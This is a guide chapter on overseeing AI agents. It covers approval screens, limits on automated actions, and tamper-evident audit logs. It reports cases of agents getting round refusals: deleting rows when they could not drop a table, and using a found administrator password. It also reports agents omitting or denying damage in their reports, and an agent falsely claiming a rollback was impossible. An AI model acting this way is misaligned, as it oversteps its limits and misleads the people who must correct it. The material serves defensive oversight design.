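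The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort. An approval screen creates the same problem if accepting takes one click and refusing requires filling out a form.

### What an acceptance rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

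These rates don't show how many harmful requests users accept, because even a good reviewer would approve nearly every request from a mostly harmless agent. Suppose an agent makes 400 requests a day, two of them harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%, a reviewer who missed one of the two would approve 99.75%, and one who never read anything would approve 100%.

A 97% approval rate means that users are interrupted about 33 times for every action they refuse. The rate excludes actions that never produce a prompt, and Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than commands, but they may also dislike plans more often for reasons unrelated to safety.

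In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The software never ran the command, whatever the tester answered. Testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Claude Code's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic reported the results while explaining why it had made the classifier the default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

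Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approvals are hasty. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. It was higher among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among the others (43%). Warning staff about past accidents may therefore bring little improvement on its own.

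Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. This is only a correlation, but it is some reason to give approvers something specific to inspect.

### When requests outnumber reviewers

An agent can produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code.

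By April 2026, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had risen to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, but by the end was approving roughly twice as many without comment as at the start.

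A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't measure how many changes nobody read. He and colleagues also didn't find a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, though they warn that this measure misses defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. Reviewers also spent longer on changes labelled as AI-authored, which took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

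The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, and a faulty code change is often easier to reverse than a deletion in production. But its target counted merged changes and didn't measure how thorough the reviews were, so the company could meet it even as reviews became less thorough. A database team that adds agents should track how many requests each approver receives and limit new requests when approvers can't keep up.

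### The load of 400 requests a day

Reviewing the 400 hypothetical requests at 20 seconds each would take about 2 hours 13 minutes. If the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, one harmful action still gets through each day.

Suppose instead that a rule sends only 20 requests to her, based on how the company rated each operation, and lets the other 380 run. The number of harmful actions that pass is:

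harmful requests × (1 − share sent to review × share the reviewer catches)

If the 20 requests she reviews include 90% of the harmful ones and she catches 90% of those, 2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.38 harmful requests a day get through. She could spend five minutes on each of the 20 and finish in 1 hour 40 minutes.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests she sees | Share she catches | Harmful actions that pass each day |
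|---|---|---|---|
| She reviews all 400 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| She reviews 20 and checks better | 1.8 | 90% | 0.38 |
| She reviews 20 and checks no better | 1.8 | 50% | 1.10 |
| She reviews all 400 at the rate in Anthropic's test | 2 | 13.6% | 1.73 |

All the catch rates except Anthropic's are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If the shorter list doesn't improve her checking, the company is slightly worse off than before, because the rule misses some harmful requests too. The rule helps only if she catches more than about 56% of the harmful requests she sees.

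Showing people fewer approval prompts may not be enough to help them block more unrequested actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who judged all 18 blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and people judged the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, of which they blocked 53.9%.

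A third group wrote its own rules in advance and blocked only 39.6%. Participants mostly chose "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The sessions averaged only 11 minutes and involved errands such as travel bookings, so Yan's results provide little evidence about fatigue after hundreds of requests. They suggest that an approver with fewer requests to review also needs better information and must use the extra time to review them carefully.

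Even at 0.38 a day, about 11 harmful actions would pass in a month. That might be tolerable if each one takes ten minutes to reverse, but it would be far too many if they included dropped tables, so the agent should only advise on dropping tables.

### Measuring the catch rates with test requests

A team can measure both rates by mixing requests it knows are harmful with real ones, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The approval software marks each test request, hides the mark from the reviewer, and never runs the request, even if she approves it. Some test requests should contain obvious mistakes and others subtle ones, such as an otherwise correct deletion aimed at the wrong database.

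Harmful test requests should enter before the rule that selects requests for review, so that the team can measure both the rule and the reviewer. For example, if the team submits 60 test requests, and the rule sends 50 of them to the reviewer, who refuses 45, then the rule caught 83% of the tests and the reviewer caught 90% of those she saw. With only 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval for her rate runs from about 78% to 97%. At one test per working day, submitting all 60 would take 12 weeks.

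Reading a random sample of the unreviewed requests is much slower. With 0.2 harmful actions among 380 each day, a person who read 20 a day would come across a harmful one about every 95 days. Sampling is still worth doing because it can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to seed.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. The team can reduce this problem by keeping seeded requests rare and telling the reviewer that a request was a test as soon as she has decided on it. Reviewers who know about the tests may read more carefully than usual, so the measured rate may be somewhat too high. As in the agent's own trial, the team should also include harmless requests and count needless refusals.

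### What an approval request should contain

Approvers often see a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of a command that removes old build files and recompiles a program, which can be harmless in one project and dangerous in another. It proposes running the command once in an isolated copy, recording its effects, and basing the decision on them.

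For a database deletion, a trial run inside a transaction can provide the same information. The table uses invented details to compare two requests for the furniture company's clean-up.

| What the approver needs | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not stated | shop_staging, as read from the open connection |
| Reason | "Routine clean-up" | The developer's own words: "clear out the test data" |
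| Effect | The text of a delete command | The command, plus its effect: 300 of 40,300 orders and 640 linked items deleted, with 20 sample orders to read |
| How to undo it | Not stated | The software keeps a copy of the rows for 30 days; a test restore took four minutes |
| Checks | "I have verified that this is safe" | A trial run matched the developer's count of 300; nobody has checked whether colleagues are using the database |
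| Possible answers | "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again", "No" | "Approve once", "Refuse this command", "Refuse this approach" |

Ordinary software should fill in the environment, row counts and test results in an approval request, because a request written by the agent repeats the agent's mistakes. Approval should cover only the command and effects shown on the screen. If the real run deletes a different number of orders than the screen showed, the software should roll it back and ask again.

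*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends distinguishing between refusing a single command and refusing the whole approach. In the LibreDB study, some agents that couldn't drop a table deleted its rows instead. Refusing only the first command leaves an agent free to try a similar workaround, whereas refusing the approach tells it to stop. The software still has to enforce the refusal, because an agent may ignore it. The paper also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. That is a good reason to leave "don't ask again" off any approval prompt for production.

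A long justification from the agent may make the developer more likely to approve a command without checking it properly. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, though they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. The approval screen could therefore ask the developer how many orders she expects to delete before it shows her the agent's command and the number of orders it would delete.

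Showing approvers how reliable the AI is can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without reliability signals. Half of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw the model's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation based on three other models scored 7.6 percentage points higher. A database team could show the agent's measured success rate on the type of task, along with a second model's warning. The second model will miss errors it shares with the agent.

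### Two approvers

For a few operations, such as a bulk change to customers' balances, a company may require two people to approve. If each would independently miss half of the harmful requests, together they would miss only a quarter. But if the second person approves whenever the first has, the company still misses half and pays for twice the work. The software should therefore hide the first person's decision until the second has decided.

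The approval system should also reject two approvals from the same person under different accounts, and the agent must have no way to approve its own requests. The developer who gave the agent its task can be one of the two, since she knows what she meant, but the other should be someone who knows the data and doesn't need the work finished that day.

In the example of 20 reviewed requests, adding a second, independent reviewer who also catches 90% of the harmful requests they see would reduce the harmful actions that pass from 0.38 to about 0.22 a day. Improving the rule so that it sends 99% of harmful requests to a single reviewer would have the same effect. The company should compare the cost of both before it doubles the reviewing work.

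### Emergencies and unanswered requests

An approval gate can prolong an outage if the approver is asleep. Companies can prepare an emergency account that lets an on-call engineer bypass the gate. The engineer should use it herself, and its password should be stored where the agent can't read it. The software should alert a colleague as soon as she logs in, end her access after a set time such as an hour, and keep a record for somebody to review the next day. Even this account shouldn't be able to delete backups, because no outage requires deleting them. If engineers use the account every week, the normal gate is probably too slow or requires approval for too many actions.

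When nobody answers a request, the safe default for most changes is to refuse them. Treating silence as consent would only delay a harmful command until the timer ran out. Requests should also expire, because a person who approves one at nine in the morning may be relying on a row count from the previous evening. The software can pass an urgent request to a second person before it expires. If nobody answers in time, the software should tell the agent to stop that task rather than look for another way to do it.

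Doing nothing can also cause harm. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and contrasts this with an aircraft in flight, which somebody or something must stabilise. A database whose disk will be full in 20 minutes is closer to the aircraft, since it may stop accepting orders if nobody responds. The team should choose an easily reversed response beforehand, such as adding a limited amount of storage. The agent may take that one step if its approval request expires unanswered, but it must still wait for a person before deleting old records to free space.

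## Limiting automated decisions that affect many systems

Requiring a person's approval works only if that person has time to respond. Some systems must decide within seconds, many times a day, whether to add servers, switch to a standby, redirect web traffic to another site, place a trade or turn up the heat in a furnace. Each decision may be small, but a mistake can reach hundreds of machines before anyone reads an alert, so people must set limits on these decisions beforehand.

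Two well-documented failures show what happens when those limits are missing or unenforced. Both happened because conventional programs followed rules that people had written, and neither involved a language model.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS rents to customers and uses for many of its own services. Programs find it by name, and DNS, the internet's directory, supplies the network addresses for that name. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly writes plans that list which machines should serve each name. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that one can carry on if another fails. Late on 19 October 2025, two Enactors in AWS's Northern Virginia region interfered with each other:

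1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, started to apply it, and ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been right at the start but was now out of date.
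4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deleted the old plan and with it every address for the name.
5. The deletion left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

Engineers identified DNS as the cause within 50 minutes and restored the records after just over two and a half hours. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours because other automated systems also had problems. The system that manages AWS's rental servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. The attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, so the system made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and the system began to recover only when engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of it.

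Later that morning, new servers came into use before their network settings had arrived, so health checks failed on working machines. The load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, removed those machines and put them back when the next check passed. This switching overloaded the checking system, and the delayed checks set off an automatic failover that removed more capacity. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and engineers turned off the failover at 9:36, which brought the healthy machines back.

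AWS then disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer may remove when health checks fail.

### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described Knight's failure in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

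In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused an old setting as its "on" switch, and on the eighth server that setting turned on the old code instead. The old code had once stopped trading when it filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares and never retested the code.

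On 1 August, the old code processed 212 customer orders and made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had warnings and a limit, but neither could stop the orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old code, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't linked to the software that sent orders. If the positions had grown evenly, they would have passed the limit within the first second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

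Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting the system, so staff looked for the cause while it kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and quoted prices from it on Monday morning. This cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC found that it hadn't broadly considered whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

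An AI agent that reads text might have connected the 97 emails at Knight with that week's software release. But it would be more prone to the timing error at AWS, because it may spend minutes reasoning between reading a value and acting on it. An unenforced limit would be as useless with an agent as it was at Knight.

### When a wrong reading appears to confirm itself

Suppose the furniture company's website runs on 20 servers. At peak, the site receives 2,400 requests a second, or 120 per server, and each server can handle 160. An agent removes any server that responds too slowly to its health check.

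A fault in the monitoring network delays the answers from six healthy servers, so the agent removes them. The remaining 14 receive 171 requests a second each, more than they can handle. They slow down and fail their checks, so the agent removes some of them too, which further increases the load on the rest.

By this point the readings are accurate, because the servers really are overloaded. An engineer who opens the log will see an agent responding sensibly to a spreading failure, and a second model given the same log may well produce the same assessment. But customers were placing orders at the normal rate when the first six checks failed, which is evidence that the agent was wrong. The agent should therefore have to compare the health checks with a measurement from another source before it removes anything.

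### Several agents acting on one fault

Agents can also make a fault worse by each responding to it separately. In another invented case, a long-running report locks a table in a company's database, and pages that need the table start to load slowly. A scaling agent responds by adding ten web servers. Each opens 20 connections to the database, raising demand from 400 connections to 600. The database accepts only 500, so it refuses some of them. An incident-response agent takes the refusals as a sign that the database is failing and switches to the standby, which is a minute behind. The company loses a minute of orders, although stopping the report would have solved the problem.

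During the AWS outage, failed health checks similarly caused automation to shut down servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, while AWS still had trouble starting new ones.

The company can reduce this risk by allowing only one agent at a time to change a given service, while the others only monitor and report. Limits should also apply to the agents' combined actions. If each of three agents is allowed to remove three servers, together they can remove nine, and the remaining 11 would each receive 218 requests a second.

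### Many firms relying on one model

Companies that use the same model can make the same mistake at the same time. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the EU's financial stability monitor, the European Systemic Risk Board, makes this argument about finance. Institutions that rely on the same model or data may take similar positions and react to news in the same way. A flaw in the model or a corrupt data update could then make them fail at the same time. Traditional stress tests may miss this risk because they trace which institutions are exposed to each other, not which ones share a supplier.

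The average failure rate does not show how likely systems are to fail together. In a hypothetical example, 20 companies each have a 1% chance a month of wrongly switching to the same backup data centre, which has room for four of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more switch in the same month is about one in 730,000. If all the errors come from one shared flaw, there is a one in 100 chance each month that all 20 switch together. The expected number of errors is the same in both cases, one every five months.

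Cecchetti and colleagues reason about these risks but don't measure their size. They acknowledge that herding existed before AI, since four suppliers already provide more than half of financial risk management systems. Sudden crashes caused by high-speed trading have so far done limited damage, and prices have recovered quickly. Cecchetti and colleagues worry that AI could speed up reactions in other parts of the financial system and make them harder to stop.

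They expect existing regulatory tools to be largely sufficient once adjusted. One is the circuit breaker, which halts trading in an asset when its price crosses a set threshold. They say authorities may need to use circuit breakers more widely and more often, but they also cite research that found prices swing much more near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely.

A single company can reserve its own space at the backup site and keep a fixed rule for switching to it, though it can't impose a halt on its competitors. Using a different supplier's model would help only partly, because models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

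### Working out a cap

The furniture company can calculate how many servers its agents may remove:

cap = total servers − servers needed at peak − reserve for ordinary failures

The website receives 2,400 requests a second and each server can handle 160, so it needs 15 of its 20 servers. The company keeps two more in reserve, so it caps automated removals at three servers, or 15%. With this cap, the faulty monitoring network would have taken three healthy servers out of service instead of starting a collapse. The other 17 would have received 141 requests a second each, which they can handle.

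The company also has to limit how fast the agents use up the cap. Its on-call engineer needs 20 minutes to log in. If the agents are allowed to remove one server every ten minutes, they will have removed three by the time she can act. If they could remove one every 30 seconds, they would reach the cap within a minute, before she could step in.

The cap also limits how agents can respond to real failures. If five servers break at once, the agents can remove only three, and the two left in service will fail about 12% of requests until the engineer arrives, which is still much better than losing the whole site. The company should recalculate the cap when traffic grows. At 2,800 requests a second, the website needs 18 servers and the cap falls to zero, so the company would have to add servers before letting an agent remove any.

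### Setting the other limits

| Limit | Invented setting | Reason for the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per hour | One removal every ten minutes | The engineer needs 20 minutes to log in |
| Share of servers | Three of 20 | The calculation above |
| Automatic pause | No removals while orders are 30% below normal for that hour | Past records show few such drops without a fault |
| Age of data | No action on readings more than 60 seconds old | Readings arrive every 20 seconds, so three have gone missing |
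| Stop control | An engineer can cut off every agent within two minutes | The team timed it in a drill |
| Safe state | The last set of servers and routes that worked | The team has rehearsed returning to it |

Ordinary software that sits between the agent and the servers should enforce these limits. The pause can apply only to removing servers, so the agent can still add them, up to a separate cap, during a genuine surge in traffic.

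The check on the age of data has to happen at the moment of the change. AWS's Enactor checked its plan once and then spent a long time applying it. In a database, a single statement can do both:

```sql
UPDATE routing SET plan = 97
WHERE service = 'shop' AND plan < 97;
```

If plan 120 is already in force, the condition is false and the statement changes nothing, however long the agent took to send it. The software should also reject implausible values, such as a plan with no addresses. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-checking system if it did not respond. During the outage, the system gave invalid responses instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

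The stop control should use an account that the agent can't enter or alter, and it should cancel queued commands as well as new ones. It must also work when the main system doesn't. For about an hour and a half during the AWS outage, many customers had trouble signing in to AWS's management console, so they might not have been able to use a stop button there. The team should write down when to use the control, for example if the agents reach their cap twice in an hour, so that an engineer can use it without first finding the cause or asking a manager.

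Reverting to the previous version doesn't necessarily restore a safe state, as Knight found when it removed its new software. Stopping a system may also leave problems to fix. Knight still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions after its orders stopped.

### Physical plant

Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as dams, wastewater works and factory machinery. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they may be unreliable and can fabricate information.

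Several of CISA's recommendations amount to keeping safety functions independent of the AI. CISA advises operators to limit the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and make sure they can switch back to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. It prefers designs in which the plant sends data to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back into the plant.

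Suppose the furniture company dries timber in a kiln, and an AI system sets the heating to keep it at 70°C. The temperature sensor starts to read 15 degrees too low, so the system heats the kiln to 85°C while its screen shows 70. As the error grows, the system adds more heat. A separate cut-out turns off the heating at 90°C, but it protects the kiln only if it has its own sensor and the AI can't change the cut-out's threshold.

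Some plant owners don't know how much control they have handed over to AI. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 37% of organisations were using or piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI systems in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to control systems, and respondents weren't sure about another 26%. The equipment maker, the cloud host and the AI supplier may each document only their own part of the system.

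The survey recommends placing checks between the AI and the controller. These would reject values outside the equipment's limits, restrict how fast a value can change, flag unusual values, and require a person to approve safety-related changes. For the kiln, the checks might refuse any target above 80°C and any rise of more than two degrees in ten minutes. They wouldn't detect the faulty sensor, because the target stays at 70°C, so the company also needs the separate cut-out.

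Later official guidance covers related subjects. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on AI agents, which CISA co-released in May 2026, isn't specific to physical plant. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes newer guidance from the US National Security Agency on continuously verifying users, devices and communications in operational technology. Such checks should help keep intruders away from the kiln's controls, but they wouldn't stop an authorised AI system from overheating the timber.

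## Keeping records of what the agent did

When a harmful change gets past every permission, check and limit, people have to work out what the agent did before they can repair the damage. SaaStr's account of the Replit deletion doesn't reproduce the commands, so outsiders can't tell exactly how the records disappeared. An audit log, which records who did what, when and with what result, would have shown how.

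### What an investigator needs to know

After a loss, an investigator has to answer several questions:

- Which command removed the data, on which system, and at what moment?
- Who asked for the work, and in what words?
- What had the agent read before it chose that command?
- Who approved it, and what did the approval screen show?
- Which records are missing or different, and what else did the agent change?
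- Which other tasks used the same model, instructions and account?

In the DataTalks.Club case, the third question mattered most, because a command log alone wouldn't have shown that Terraform was reading the old state file.

The entry below records the furniture company's clean-up of shop_staging, with invented details. The last column names the software that supplies each field, because anything the agent fills in itself is only the agent's claim.

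| Field | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Number, time and task | Entry 58; 8 October 2026, 14:32:07 UTC; task clean-0831 | Log service |
| Person | staff-117, developer | Company sign-in system |
| Agent | cleanup-agent, using the account agent_cleanup on shop_staging | Database connection |
| Model version | example-model 4.2, released 15 September 2026 | Software that runs the agent |
| Instruction | "Clear out the test data"; standing instructions, version 14 | Software that runs the agent |
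| Data read | Three columns of orders; a count of 40,300 and 20 sample rows | Software that runs the queries |
| Exact command | `DELETE FROM orders WHERE email LIKE '%@example.com'` | Software that runs the queries |
| Approval | Shown to staff-117 at 14:30:48 with a count of 300 orders and 640 linked items; approved at 14:31:40 | Approval software |
| Result | 300 orders and 640 items deleted; committed | Software that runs the queries |
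| State before | 40,300 orders; fingerprint of the 40,000 real orders: c41f | Checking program |
| State after | 40,000 orders; same fingerprint; structure and permissions unchanged | Checking program |

A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from data. If the data changes, the code changes too. A fingerprint of 40,000 orders costs much less to store than a copy of them, but it can't show which order changed.

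The task number should appear in every system's records, so that an investigator can match the approval with the deletion. Recording the exact command is just as important. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the seven minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard for agent identity include the requested action but not the values that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. Under such a standard, "deleted rows from orders" could mean that the agent deleted 300 test orders or every order in the shop.

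Records of approvals need detail too. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't capture how people delegated the work and oversaw it. The entry above shows that the developer saw the correct count and took 52 seconds to decide, but not whether she understood what she was approving.

### Why the agent's own account can't replace the log

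Replit's agent told Lemkin a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. The PocketOS "confession" is also weak evidence, because a model wrote it after the deletion, in answer to Crane's question. The model could draw on the text of the session, including any reasoning it had written at the time, but had no other record of why it chose the command. It could have written an equally fluent explanation if the real cause had been different. A record of the request kept by Railway, the hosting company, could show which token the agent used and which volume it named.

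In the LibreDB study of agents' database mistakes, Kaya and colleagues compared agents' reports with the changes they found in each database. In 739 of the main trials, agents did some damage, such as losing protected records or changing something outside the task. In 149 of those (20.2%), they left no usable account of it. In 123 of the 149, the agent wrote no report, and in all but one of these it had used up its 15 turns. In the other 26, the agent omitted or denied the change in its report.

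These figures come from a recount after the main analysis. The scoring program had flagged 49 written reports, but the researchers read them and found that 23 were accurate. They didn't reread the reports that the program had passed, so the true share could be above 20%. The models were also small, and a stronger agent might finish its reports more often.

Most of the agents left a usable report, and one disclosed that it had used an administrator's password it had found to drop a table. Reports are therefore worth keeping as leads. But an agent writes its report last, so an agent that stops early may never write one. Software that logs each command as it runs doesn't depend on the agent finishing.

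### How a hash chain reveals an edit

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a mistake in it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by linking the entries through hashes, which are fingerprints of the kind described above. Each entry stores the previous entry's hash and its own, which a program calculates from the previous hash and the entry's content. The method is much older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

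Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash. The invented example here uses a much weaker rule that a reader can check by hand:

hash = last three digits of (7 × previous hash + number of rows)

The first entry takes 1 as its previous hash. The agent was supposed to delete 300 test orders, but this time it deletes 340.

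| Entry | Action | Rows | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count all orders | 40,300 | 001 | 7 + 40,300 = 40,307 | 307 |
| 2 | Delete orders | 340 | 307 | 2,149 + 340 = 2,489 | 489 |
| 3 | Count remaining orders | 39,960 | 489 | 3,423 + 39,960 = 43,383 | 383 |

Someone then changes 340 to 300 in entry 2 to hide the loss of 40 real orders. A checking program recalculates the hash as 449 (2,149 + 300 = 2,449), but the entry still stores 489, so the program reports a break. If that person also replaces 489 with 449, entry 2 passes the check, but entry 3 still stores 489 as its previous hash, so the program reports a break there.

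*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service that authorises agents' actions and keeps a chain of this kind. The service also numbers the entries and includes each entry's number in its hash, so its checker can tell a missing entry from an altered one.

### What a valid chain can hide

The forger can rewrite entry 3 as well. If it records 40,000 remaining orders and takes 449 as its previous hash, its new hash is 143 (3,143 + 40,000 = 43,143). All three entries now pass the check. The chain now ends in 143 instead of 383, but nobody will notice unless they have kept a copy of the old value. Without that copy, nobody will notice if the forger deletes entry 3 either, because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

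The company should therefore send the latest hash at short intervals to storage that the log's administrators can't change. If it does this every five minutes, a forger can rewrite at most the last five minutes of entries without detection. The storage should belong to a different team or, better, a different organisation. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that even an append-only log, to which entries can only be added, requires trust in its operator if the operator controls the whole system.

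Copying the hash elsewhere doesn't help with an event that never entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a chained log for agents, expressly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao illustrates the problem with two possible histories behind a log that contains two approved deletions. In one history, these were the only deletions. In the other, the agent also made a third without approval, and its software didn't log it. The log is identical and its hashes are valid in both cases, so nobody can tell from the log alone which history is true.

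Zhao cites a preprint by Dai and colleagues in which the software running an agent kept a chained log of its own activity. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. The chain detected none of them, but a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

For a database agent, the database can keep the second record. PostgreSQL doesn't log ordinary statements by default, but an administrator can turn on statement logging, and an account like agent_cleanup can't turn it off. A program can then check each log for entries missing from the other. If the database recorded a deletion that is missing from the agent's log, the agent may have bypassed the logging software, the software may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Giving the agent an account that no person uses makes the last explanation much less likely.

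These gaps also limit what a company can claim. Suppose it tells customers that a person approves every deletion in production. An auditor can disprove this by finding one deletion without an approval, if the approval records for that period are complete, but can confirm it only by matching every deletion with an approval. If the company has lost an hour of approval records, the auditor can't tell whether the deletions in that hour were approved. Zhao advises auditors to report them as undecidable and name the missing record. Zhao developed these rules with constructed examples and hasn't tested how well auditors apply them.

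### Where to keep the log

An agent's mistakes can damage a log kept in the agent's own database. In the LibreDB study, the shop's audit log lost protected records in 53 trials when agents had to free disk space. In another trial, an agent cut Kafka's retention period for the production audit log from seven days to four.

Ordinary database operations can erase log entries too. If the software writes an entry in the same transaction as the change, a rollback removes both, so the log doesn't show that the agent attempted the change. Restoring a backup also removes every entry written since the backup was made, including those that explain why the restore was necessary. The log therefore belongs in a separate system, under an account that the agent's credentials can't access.

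The software that runs the agent's commands should have write-only access to the log, so it can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. The agent itself needs no access. If it could read the log, it might find passwords there or obey a logged instruction that a customer had typed into a delivery note.

The software should write a log entry before it sends each command and another when the result arrives. If it crashes in between, the first entry shows an investigator which command may have run. The software should also make no changes in production while it can't reach the log, because they would go unrecorded at a time when several systems may be failing. An engineer using the emergency account may have to work without the log, so a second system needs to record that account's activity.

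### Secrets, personal data and retention

Detailed logs can expose sensitive data. The command that created the agent_cleanup account contained its password, and PostgreSQL may write that password to its log if statement logging is on. Prompts and query results may include customers' addresses. The software should remove passwords before it writes an entry, because a log designed to prevent changes is hard to edit later.

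Personal data is harder to leave out of the log, because an investigator may need to know whose records the agent deleted. The log can often hold order numbers instead of names. If the log has to include the content itself, the company can delete that content later without breaking the hash chain. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the hash covers a fingerprint of the content, and the content is encrypted in a separate column. When the retention period ends, the service clears that column, keeps the rest of the entry and adds a new entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies because the service keeps the fingerprint. Somebody could still guess an email address, calculate its fingerprint and look for a match, so the fingerprint should be calculated with a secret key.

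The retention period should depend on how long a mistake can stay hidden. If only a yearly report uses a table, nobody may notice for a year that the table is gone. The furniture company might keep commands, approvals and counts for 13 months, but the contents of deleted rows for only 30 days. Azure SQL Database keeps its tuning history for 21 days, which would be too short to trace a mistake like this.

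### Reading the log

A log that nobody reads prevents nothing, and neither did the 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff failed to act on.

Alerts are the fastest use of a log, but they have to be selective. On seven of the systems in the LibreDB study, between 12% and 58% of trials with restricted accounts had at least one refused statement, although the count included some failed logins and syntax errors. If 30% of an agent's 200 daily runs did the same, an alert for each would produce 60 a day. A shorter list of triggers is more useful:

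- a deletion without a matching approval, or with a different row count from the approved one
- an attempt to log in under another account
- a refused command followed by a different one with the same effect, such as deleting every row after the database refuses to empty the table
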